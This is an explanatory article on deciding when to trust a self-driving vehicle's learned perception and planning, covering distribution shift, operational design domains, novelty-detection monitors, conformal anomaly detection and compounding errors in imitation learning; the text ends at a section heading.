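# Trusting a self-driving vehicle's learned perception and planning by similarity to its training data

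## How a learned driving system works and what trusting it means

A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a person continuously at the controls. Its software must work out what is on the road and then choose where to go next. Developers increasingly use neural networks for both tasks. These are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on recorded driving. Because nobody writes down the rules a network ends up following, developers can't read them to learn in advance which situations it will handle badly. One long-standing proposal is to trust a learned component's output, and any action based on it, only to the extent that the present situation resembles the component's training data.

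### From sensors to a planned path

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving vehicle as a chain of separate modules. When the vehicle approaches a marked crossing where a woman with a pushchair is waiting at the kerb, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the scene, and a localisation step places the vehicle on a map. The perception component turns the raw measurements into a description of the road and its users, including the crossing ahead, a van parked on the right and a pedestrian standing still. The prediction component extends this description a few seconds into the future, perhaps with one version in which the woman waits and another in which she steps out. The planner picks a path and speed for the next few seconds, here probably a gentle slowdown, and a controller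 converts them into steering and braking. The chain then runs again on new measurements.

Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so a plan can be correct given its inputs and still be dangerous. If the perception component labels the woman and the pushchair as a street sign, the prediction component will forecast that nothing is going to move, which would be correct for a sign, and the planner will hold the vehicle's speed.

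In this modular stack, engineers can inspect the description that one module passes to the next, or replace one module and leave the rest alone. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the interfaces between modules as brittle, because engineers may train perception for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and each hand-over can lose information that the sensors captured. Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor data to planned path, so that training uses errors in the final path to correct perception as well. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of handwritten code.

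The contrast is less clear in deployed systems. Many end-to-end systems still produce object lists or maps as intermediate outputs, and Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because training ties those outputs to the driving task. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid that carries passengers today. One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, runs alongside it to handle rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate layer checks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the rival designs have converged.

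In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warns of competitors' reliance on single end-to-end models, since even the largest AI models still hallucinate. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but a modular or hybrid system does expose a list of objects that other software can check, while a pure end-to-end network exposes little between the pixels and the path except its latent representation, the numbers it computes internally.

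### Training on recorded driving

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent routes to an end-to-end system. Imitation usually comes first. A fleet records pairs (x, y), where x is what the sensors registered at some moment, together with the vehicle's speed and route, and y is the path the human driver then took. Training adjusts the network f so as to shrink the average error over the n recorded pairs,

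(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures the gap between the network's path and the driver's. For a perception component, y is a set of labels, for instance boxes that people drew around pedestrians. Reinforcement learning, where developers add it, rewards the network for safe and smooth driving, often in simulation. Nebot and Berrio Perez see its main use in rare situations, for which the recordings hold few examples or none, and in which human drivers may have reacted inconsistently anyway.

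Developers then test the network on recordings that they held back. A good score carries over to tomorrow's drive under the assumption that tomorrow's inputs and the training examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution, the training distribution P. The test score estimates the expected error under P. If the inputs on the road also come from P, the vehicle's average error will be close to that estimate. If they come from some other distribution Q, the score is still a valid estimate of the error under P, but it doesn't estimate the error under Q, which is the one that matters on the road. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the assumption of a shared distribution the "closed-world assumption" and note that developers often make it for machines that will work in an open world.

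An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when P would produce it rarely or never. Because "rarely" leaves room for judgement, it helps to speak in degrees. The match is the degree to which a situation on the road resembles the training data, by some stated measure, and a novelty score is a number that rises as the match gets worse. P is partly a fiction, because nobody can write it down and we have only the recordings that particular cars made on particular streets. Neighbouring frames of one drive are also nearly copies of each other, so they don't resemble independent draws from P.

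Planners have an extra difficulty because their output changes their next input. For example, a slightly wide turn might leave the car too near the kerb. Competent drivers seldom end up there, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back. The next plan is then a little worse, and the error grows. Guan and colleagues describe this compounding as a known weakness of pure imitation. To counter it, ChauffeurNet, an earlier learned planner, was trained on data with artificial disturbances added. A drive can therefore start well inside the training distribution and leave it through the vehicle's own small mistakes, even on an ordinary street in good weather.

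### Changed inputs and changed answers

The distribution of recorded pairs is the product of two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either can change. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is what the right answer is for a given input.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. The standard example is a network trained on daytime images and then used at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be labeled as pedestrians. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) measured the effect with a small object detector and five training sets of 40,000 images each. The scores were in mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. When trained only on day images, the detector scored 31.8% at night. When half of the training images were taken at night, it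 scored 45.5%. With only 5,000 night images in the set, it scored 41.9%, about three quarters of that gain. The detector is old and the preprint has a single author, so the absolute scores mean little for a current robotaxi. The comparison is still clean, because the amount of training data stays fixed and only the mix varies.

In a concept shift, P(x) stays the same but P(y | x) changes. On an empty two-way street with no markings, for example, the right answer is to keep right in Pittsburgh and left in Singapore, even if the two camera images are identical. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a relevant experiment on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives from four cities. Each run fine-tuned a planner on three of the cities and evaluated it on all four. The planner's gains carried over almost fully among Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, but only partly to Singapore, the only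 one of the four cities with left-hand traffic.

A real move between cities mixes the two kinds of change. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained an end-to-end planner called SparseDrive on Boston recordings alone. In Boston, its planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the path the recorded car took, and its collision rate was 0.01%. In three Singapore districts, the average distance was between 1.06 and 1.32 metres and the collision rate between 0.10% and 0.51%. These tests replay recordings, so the planner's choices did not affect what happened next. The tests also don't separate the effect of unfamiliar streets from the effect of driving on the left. Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to Britain among the causes of covariate shift, which seems only half right because that move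 also mixes the two kinds of change.

The distinction limits any measure of similarity that compares only inputs. Such a measure can detect the change from day to night, but the empty street in Singapore may score as an excellent match to the training data even though the learned answer is wrong there.

### The operational design domain

Developers also specify in words the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they designed the vehicle to drive itself. These conditions are called its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, an engineering standard on driving automation, and mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. Standardland's online glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

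The same vehicle could meet a burning car at noon, on a street inside its area, while driving at 20 miles per hour. Every condition of the ODD would hold, but the training recordings may contain no burning car. If the lane beside the fire is physically clear, a planner that has learned only to use clear lanes could drive straight past the flames. Waymo uses the example of a burning vehicle to explain why its system includes a vision-language model, which can prompt the self-driving car to turn around or take another route.

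Hodge and colleagues make the same distinction using a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may never be learned if only a handful of training images show it. The detector may also learn some signs badly even with plenty of images. Training data can also cover conditions outside the ODD, as when a daytime-only vehicle has been trained on thousands of night recordings. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when the ODD's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. A vehicle could do that perfectly and still drive past the burning car, because all of its ODD's conditions still hold.

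### Trust, trustworthiness and what hangs on them

*Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) reports wide agreement among philosophers that trust is a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with respect to C. Social scientists often use a definition from organisational research, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Trust is therefore an attitude that A holds, while trustworthiness is a property of B, which engineers usually break down into measurable properties such as reliability and safety.

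People may trust a system less or more than its trustworthiness warrants. Hoppe and colleagues cite a German survey in which about half of 1,000 respondents would not use an autonomous vehicle or were unsure. They also discuss overtrust, as when drivers leave everything to an assisted car and use their phones. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) call a system trustworthy when people are justified in trusting it. Such a system need not be able to handle every situation. A shuttle that stops and calls an operator at every flooded street can be trustworthy about floods even if it cannot cross them.

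When engineers say that a vehicle trusts a plan, they mean that its software passes the plan to the controls. The vehicle can follow the plan, follow it more slowly, or drop it for a fallback such as stopping or asking a remote operator. A runtime monitor is software that makes this decision while the vehicle drives. It usually computes a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

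The check can raise a false alarm, rejecting a good plan and making the vehicle brake or stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in fast traffic. It can also miss a failure and let a bad plan through. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. Hodge and colleagues therefore want requirements to state both, as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%.

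To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random failure above a random success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a monitor gave two failures the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes the scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, five are in the right order, and the exception is the failure at 0.4 and the success at 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.3, this monitor catches both failures and raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses the failure at 0.4.

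AUROC doesn't account for how rare failures are, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable on the road. If one plan in 10,000 is bad, a million plans will include about 100 bad ones. A monitor that catches 95% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones would catch 95 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, about 105 for every bad plan caught.

Researchers and companies disagree about how to decide when to trust a learned driving system. One view, trust by match, is that the vehicle should rely on a learned output to the extent that the situation resembles the training data, because performance depends heavily on that resemblance, as Braat and colleagues hold. A second view, trust by predicted failure, relies on a failure predictor, a monitor trained to estimate the chance or size of an error, whatever its cause. A third favours outside checks, in which a separate system tests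 every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these checks non-negotiable. A fourth view, trust in broad training and reasoning, is that a vehicle whose models have learned from enough varied data, and can reason about a strange scene, may cope with situations that have no close match in its driving records.

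## The view that trust should follow similarity to the training data

The argument that trust should follow similarity to the training data starts from the average error that training reduces. Each term in that average measures the error on one recorded situation. If a function g is zero at all n recorded inputs and arbitrary elsewhere, the networks f and f + g have the same training error. Yet they may steer in opposite directions on a street the fleet never visited, and the recordings give no reason to prefer one over the other.

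Networks do cope with new situations, or nobody would ride in a robotaxi. Training tends to find fairly smooth functions, and correct driving is often fairly smooth too, since a slightly tighter bend needs slightly more steering. Suppose that the network's output changes by at most K₁ per unit of distance between two inputs, and that the correct output changes by at most K₂. If the nearest training example lies at distance d, and the network's error on that example is e, then its error in the new situation is at most

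e + (K₁ + K₂) · d.

With e = 0.2 metres and K₁ + K₂ = 0.5 metres per unit, the planned path is off by at most 0.7 metres at distance 1. At distance 10 the limit is 5.2 metres, which is too loose to be useful on a street. The actual error may be tiny, but the examples no longer rule out a large one. People who hold this view think a vehicle shouldn't act on an output unless the examples rule out a large error.

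The bound requires a distance measure under which nearby inputs call for similar driving, and raw pixel distance doesn't meet that requirement. When a child's foot appears from behind a parked van, only a few dozen pixels change, but the car should now brake instead of driving on. Much of the later research amounts to a search for a better distance measure.

Novelty scores also need no examples of failure. Serious errors are rare in a well-tested vehicle and dangerous to collect on purpose, and future failures may not resemble past ones. Developers can build a novelty score from the ordinary recordings they already have, and the vehicle can compute it on the road, where the right answer isn't available. The driving network itself can seldom replace a novelty score. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) point out in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that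 typical deep networks can't properly estimate whether an input is out-of-distribution.

This view leads to some unnecessary caution. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, treat an output as untrustworthy when the image is unlike the training set, and they state that they don't try to determine whether the output is correct. A network may well steer correctly on an unfamiliar road, but nobody has evidence beforehand that it will.

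### A network that redraws its input

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1992, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described how to add a reliability estimate to each steering command from ALVINN, the neural network that steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab test vehicle.

ALVINN took a coarse camera image of 30 rows by 32 columns as input and encoded the steering direction in 30 output units. Between them was a layer of hidden units, which had far fewer units than the image's 960 pixels and so couldn't carry every detail. Through training, this layer came to encode the features that recurred in the recordings, such as the position and orientation of road edges and lane markings.

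Pomerleau added a second set of 960 outputs and trained the network to do two jobs at once: to steer as a person did, and to redraw the input image from the hidden units. Training took little data. A person drove for about three minutes along a quarter to half a mile of road while a camera on the vehicle took several hundred images. On a new road, the network then produced a steering direction and a redrawn image R for every input image I. The reliability estimate was the correlation between the two images,

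ρ(I, R) = (avg(I · R) − avg(I) · avg(R)) / (σ(I) · σ(R)),

where avg(I · R) is the average, over all 960 positions, of the input value times the redrawn value, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's values. A perfect redrawing gives 1 and an unrelated one gives about 0. He preferred correlation to the plain distance between the images because a redrawing of a familiar scene can have the wrong overall brightness or contrast. If every redrawn value is half the input value, for example, the distance is large but the correlation is still 1.

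The test drive covered a quarter of a mile. The road began as a single lane, like the roads in the training images, then passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. At each point he measured the steering error, the difference in curvature between the network's turn and a person's, and plotted it beside the reconstruction error, 1 − ρ. The two errors rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92. Both were low on typical single-lane images and high at the intersection and on the two-lane street.

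The 0.92 correlation comes from one short drive with one large change in the road. Two quantities that are both low before such a change and both high after it will correlate strongly, even if they don't track each other within either part of the drive. So the result is good evidence that the score separated one-lane from two-lane road, but weaker evidence that it could rank errors among similar roads.

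The Navlab drove faster when the network reconstructed its input image accurately and slower when it did not. If a rough map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in reconstruction error indicated that the vehicle had reached it, and the system used this to correct the vehicle's estimated position. Pomerleau also trained separate networks for one-lane and two-lane roads, ran them side by side, and let the one with the more accurate reconstruction steer. Switching between several networks this way, the Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Pomerleau could train and add a new network without retraining the others. Because each network was scored separately, low scores for all of them indicated that none suited the road, which a ranking alone can't show.

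He also attributed the method's success to the network having few hidden units and being trained on a narrow range of situations. A simplified case makes both conditions plausible. A linear network with N hidden units that learns to reconstruct its input keeps the N directions in which the training images vary most (their principal components) and drops everything else. Its reconstruction error is the size of the part of a new image that lies outside those directions. With 960 hidden units, it could copy any image, so the error would be zero for both a familiar road and a burning car. If the training images included every kind of road, the N directions would have to represent all of them, and the error would distinguish one kind from another less well. ALVINN's units were not linear, so the argument holds only roughly for it.

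Pomerleau also noted that learning to reconstruct the input image makes the hidden units encode features that have nothing to do with steering, which could make the steering worse. He hadn't observed this, but suggested using separate hidden units for the two tasks if it happened. He left open whether reconstruction error would then still predict steering errors. Both of his conditions are the reverse of current practice, which trains much larger networks on recordings from many cities. His result is a reason to try reconstruction error on a modern system, but little evidence that it would work there.

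### Returning to a cautious rule

A novelty score protects people only if it changes what the machine does. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots*, also from Carnegie Mellon, gives two options for a robot that meets something unlike its earlier inputs. The robot can avoid the novel place, or stop and ask a person for help. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, added a third option, which is to keep going under a simpler rule.

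Richter and Roy's robot navigates by camera with a deep neural network. A second network, an autoencoder, learns only to compress an image and redraw it, a task ALVINN was trained on in addition to steering. When the autoencoder's output indicates that a camera image is novel, the robot ignores the learned predictions and returns to a cautious behaviour that its designers specified in advance. Richter and Roy wanted a separate novelty check because they doubted that ensembles and similar methods estimate uncertainty accurately for inputs very different from the training data.

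Trusting the network lets the robot drive faster. Richter explains in *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* that most practical planners for unknown spaces restrict the robot to parts of the map it has already observed, which limits performance. Predictions learned from similar places let it act on what probably lies beyond. In familiar types of environment, the camera-guided robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In another version, the planner used a Bayesian estimate of collision probability, which relied on training data in familiar situations and reverted to safe prior behaviour in novel ones. That robot drove up to twice as fast as conventional planners allowed, without collisions.

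The experiments took place in simple surroundings. According to Chen and colleagues, the camera-guided machine was a model race car in a hallway, and its novelty threshold was the 99th percentile of the autoencoder's errors on the training images. About one training image in 100 would therefore count as novel.

Mistakes of that kind slow the robot only a little, and the design makes good use of them. Richter describes a robot that can start with no training. Every place is then novel, so it drives by the cautious rule and labels its own experience as training data. As the data accumulate, more types of environment become familiar, and the robot relies on learned predictions more often. The approach requires a rule that is safe wherever the robot is, and such a rule is easier to find for a small robot in a hallway than for a car on a motorway.

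The simplest rule is to stop when the input is unlike the training data. Duckietown (2025) presents a project in which, even on small, low-cost robots, an out-of-distribution detector triggered emergency stops with a success rate of only 87.5%.

### Reconstruction error and irrelevant detail

In its basic form, the autoencoder score is the mean squared error between an image and its redrawing. If xₖ is the brightness of pixel k, x̂ₖ the redrawn value and K the number of pixels, the score is

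(1/K) · Σ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)².

Developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the driving component and compute the score for familiar images. They then choose an alarm threshold that few of these scores exceed.

The squared error treats all pixels alike, although most of them hardly matter for driving. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) illustrates the problem with a simulated robot car that should ignore an unfamiliar corridor colour but not an unfamiliar obstacle such as a traffic cone. A large wall in a new colour changes far more pixels than a small cone does, so a plain pixel score may well rate the wall as less familiar than the cone. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy themselves expected the pixel-wise error to be ineffective for training images as varied as those from real roads.

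Chen and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant detail first. They used a technique called VisualBackProp to find the pixels that contribute most to the output of a network that predicts steering angles, typically those along the edge of the road. The autoencoder then learned to redraw this map of important pixels instead of the camera image. They also replaced the squared error with the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and gives 1 for identical images. In one example, they added noise to a photograph and, separately, made it brighter, so that the squared error was almost the same, 91.7 and 90.6. The structural similarity was 0.64 for the noisy version and 0.98 for the brighter one, which fits the finding that networks of this type tolerate a change of brightness better than noise.

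For the main test, they trained on recordings from real roads in Mountain View, California, and used images from a model car on an indoor track as the novel set. The average similarity between a map and its redrawing was about 0.7 for 500 held-back road images and almost 0 for 500 indoor images, and the method classed every indoor image as novel. But a Californian road and an indoor track are easy to tell apart. When they added noise to road images instead, the two groups of scores were closer together, partly because the noisy maps still showed the lane markings.

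The driving network can also contain the autoencoder, as ALVINN did. *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) describes an end-to-end network whose latent variables are also used to detect situations for which it has had too little training.

### Distance and density in a latent representation

Another family of scores compares images by their latent representations instead of their pixels. The vehicle uses a network to map an image to its latent representation z, a point in a space of perhaps a few hundred dimensions. The network maps the training images into the same space, and the score measures how far z is from their points or how sparse those points are around it. If the network has learned useful features, two pictures of the same junction under different clouds should be close together in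 this space.

The most direct score is the average distance from z to its k nearest training points. A kernel density estimate instead places a small hump of probability on every training point and adds them up. A low total at z means a poor match. Cai and Koutsoukos object that these methods scale badly to camera images, because the nearest-neighbour score requires the vehicle to store the training set and density is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

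A cheaper method keeps only a summary of the training points. The Mahalanobis distance uses their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 then counts as 5 standard deviations in the first feature but only 0.5 in the second.

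Deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD, trains a network for this purpose. Training reduces the average squared distance between the network's outputs for the training images and a fixed centre c, so that the outputs for familiar images lie close together. A new image's score is the squared distance of its output from c. A network could meet this objective by mapping every image to c, which would make the score useless. To prevent that, designers leave out the network's bias terms, which are adjustable constants, and fix c at the average of its outputs before this training starts.

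Summaries of this kind can be misleading when the training data form separate groups. For example, a single latent feature might have daytime images near −5, night images near +5, and a mean of 0. An image at 0, perhaps taken at dusk or in thick smoke, has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and looks like a perfect match, although the nearest training example is about 5 units away. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this error, but it needs the stored data.

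Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report a harder test than telling a road from an indoor track. The training images, from a Boeing collection of airport scenes, showed only aircraft and ground vehicles, and people were the unknown class. The monitor combined an autoencoder with deep SVDD. Its AUROC was about 0.85 for separating unknown objects from known ones, rather than failures from successes. This means a random picture of a person had a lower novelty score than a random picture of an aircraft or vehicle about 15% of the time.

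### Conformal anomaly detection

None of these scores determines where the threshold should be. A squared error of 90, for example, can't be interpreted on its own. Conformal anomaly detection converts any novelty score into a number with a fixed statistical meaning.

The developer first divides the familiar recordings into a proper training set, from which the novelty score is built, and a calibration set of n further examples. The next step is to compute and store the score of each calibration example. On the road, the vehicle computes the score of the new frame, counts how many calibration scores are at least as high, and calculates

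p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1).

If 4 of n = 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most a chosen limit ε, such as 0.01.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the frames would not change the sequence's probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new frame is exchangeable with the 999 calibration frames, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks among the top five is at most 5 in 1,000. In general, a familiar frame triggers an alarm with probability at most ε. This holds for any novelty score, however poor, and without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The probability is averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new frames,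 so an unlucky set can give a somewhat higher rate. Cai and Koutsoukos omit the two added 1s from the formula, which makes little difference with the 2,040 calibration images of their main experiment.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not detection. Suppose the novelty score is a random number unrelated to the image. With ε = 0.005, the monitor would raise false alarms on 0.5% of familiar frames, as promised, but it would also detect only 0.5% of burning cars. How often the monitor detects novel inputs therefore depends on the score. In workshop slides, the machine-learning researcher Dietterich (2017) set a goal of providing guarantees on the detection of "unknown unknowns", including novel states in imitation learning, and proposed extending conformal prediction to reach it. Any such guarantee needs some assumption about novel inputs, because a novel input can have the same score as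 a familiar one.

Video fits the exchangeability assumption poorly, because the order of the frames matters. Even if the guarantee held exactly, ε = 0.01 would allow up to 720 false alarms per hour at 20 frames per second. Because neighbouring frames are so alike, these alarms would tend to come in bursts, for instance while an unusual sign is in view for a second or two. For the same reason, 999 calibration frames from ten drives contain much less information than 999 independent examples.

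One way to reduce stray alarms is to combine the p-values of several frames, usually with a martingale, which works like a running bet against the claim that the frames are familiar. The stake starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by a factor such as 1/(2√p), which is about 7 when p = 0.005, 1 when p = 0.25, and 0.5 when p = 1. If the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A run of small p-values makes the stake grow quickly, and ten frames in a row with p = 0.005 multiply it by more than 300 million. But if the ten frames are copies of one odd frame, multiplying their factors counts the same evidence ten times.

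Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this problem and try two ways around it. In one, a variational autoencoder generates several slightly different versions of each frame, and the martingale combines their p-values. These versions are exchangeable with each other, but they all come from the same frame, so they provide little independent evidence of whether that frame is familiar. The other method uses deep SVDD on a short sliding window of recent frames. They concede that these p-values may be neither independent nor uniform, and assume that frames within a short window differ mainly by noise. In both cases they chose the alarm threshold by searching over values, so the false-alarm rate is an experimental result that no theorem guarantees.

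The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour from about 100 metres away. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, applied the brakes. The training images contained only light rain, at settings from 0 to 20 out of 100. The rain affected the images but not the tyres' grip. On familiar images, the distance estimate was wrong by 0.56 metres on average. In one drive with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

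In 92 of 200 simulated drives, the rain went beyond the training range. Both methods detected all 92, and raised between zero and two false alarms in the other 108 drives, depending on the settings. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 17 to 29 metres. The search for good thresholds apparently used the same drives, so the methods would probably do worse on new ones. Even zero false alarms in 108 short drives is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3% per drive. Each simulated drive ended at the first alarm, so the experiment didn't test what the car should do next. Deep SVDD needed about 2 milliseconds per frame, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames, but the autoencoder needed about 75 milliseconds when it redrew each frame 20 times.

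In a second experiment, black lines painted on the simulated road misled an end-to-end driving network. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 drives with such lines, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The other 36 alarms correctly detected novelty but would be false alarms if used to predict crashes. Cai and Koutsoukos leave to further research how to tell from the images alone whether novelty will lead to a crash.

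Vanderbilt University, where they work, lists a family of such "assurance monitors", several of which address weaknesses of the basic scheme. One uses an autoencoder whose individual latent variables respond to particular features of the image, so an alarm can identify the feature that most likely caused it. Another, for traffic signs, requests a new sensor reading when the first doesn't allow a confident answer. Koutsoukos also describes a score that multiplies the reconstruction error by a map of the pixels the driving network relies on, much as Chen and colleagues had proposed. A further monitor checks the component's output together with its input to detect several types of shift, but it can't solve the problem of the empty street in Singapore, because the network's output depends only on its input.

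### A patent application for the similarity score

At least one company, SafeAI, Inc., has applied for a US patent on a vehicle controller that works this way. The application, *Techniques for Considering Uncertainty in Use of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Halder, 2019), covers digging and dumping machines as well as cars. In its first claim, a controller receives a sensor reading, makes a prediction with a trained model, scores the similarity between the reading and the training data, and decides from that score whether to use the prediction. The score can be a Mahalanobis distance or a cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If the similarity is below a threshold, the controller may discard the prediction, add the reading to the training data and retrain the model.

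Halder presents this check as missing from conventional systems, although the Navlab had used a similar score to set its speed and choose its steering network 27 years earlier. The application goes further with planning, where a model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an action and a separate module decides what the vehicle will do. If a model trained on residential streets in the United States has to drive through heavy traffic in Mumbai, the similarity score is very low, and the module can replace the proposed action.

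Even when a situation scores as very similar to the training data, the module also takes commands from a safety manager. The manager tracks an index of danger based on rules such as speed limits and minimum distances to other road users. As the index worsens, the manager can order the module to override the model's action, then to take a safe action such as slowing to 10 miles per hour, and finally to stop the vehicle.

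## How similarity is measured for planned actions

Reconstruction errors and latent densities measure only how similar the current scene is to the training data, but a planner's small mistakes can take the vehicle from a familiar scene into an unfamiliar one. To measure similarity for planned actions, researchers therefore compare the kind of situation the vehicle is in, the plan itself, or both with the training data.

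### How small planning errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much compounding mistakes can cost a network that learned by imitation.

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the chance that the network's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

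J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10, even though the network copies the expert in 99.9% of the expert's own situations. In the worst case, all the mistakes happen at the first step. Because ε is an average over 100 steps, the chance of a mistake at that step can be as high as 0.1. If the vehicle never recovers, the mistake adds a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive and the vehicle still never recovers, the expected cost is about 4.9. If errors didn't compound, as when a network labels 100 unrelated photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or 0.1.

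Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found a training procedure whose cost can grow in proportion to T. They call it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A first network learns from the expert's drives as usual. This network then drives, and for every situation it gets into, the expert supplies the right action. These new pairs join the old data, another network learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. In this way the training data come to include the positions too near the kerb that competent drivers avoid. The guarantee is

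J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant,

where ε′ is the error of the best single network on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, the term that grows with the length of the drive is 0.1. If recovery takes several steps and u is 5, it is 0.5. On a cliff road, where nobody can undo one wrong turn of the wheel, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the old one. The error ε′ may also be larger than ε, because the network now has to learn recoveries as well as ordinary driving. The figures of 10 and 0.1 show how the two bounds scale and are not forecasts of crashes.

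Ross and colleagues compared ordinary imitation with DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so that a badly steered kart falls off. A simple linear controller learned to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels. With ordinary imitation, more laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't teach the controller to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and it never fell after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the controller trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the data didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle. Similarly, a thousand more hours of good driving may add very little data on the situations that a self-driving car's planner gets into through its own errors.

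It is less clear how serious the problem is for modern networks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that quadratic growth is not inherent to imitation. They analyze whole drives instead of single steps. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one network capable of copying the expert exactly acts at every step, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, a penalty of −log p when the network gave probability p to the expert's action. Under these assumptions, the bound on the share of drives with any departure from the expert depends on the number of drives the expert recorded, not their length. A drive with a departure falls short of the expert by at most T, so the average shortfall grows only in proportion to T. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, measured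 relative to the total reward available, did not grow as the tasks got longer.

Human drivers vary, though, and Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless something like easy recovery holds. Probably no network can copy a driver exactly, either. Foster and colleagues also accept that ordinary imitation may be unstable in practice. So a planner probably creates some of its own mismatch, but T²ε is an upper bound, and a well-trained planner may stay far below it.

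### Counting familiar scenes

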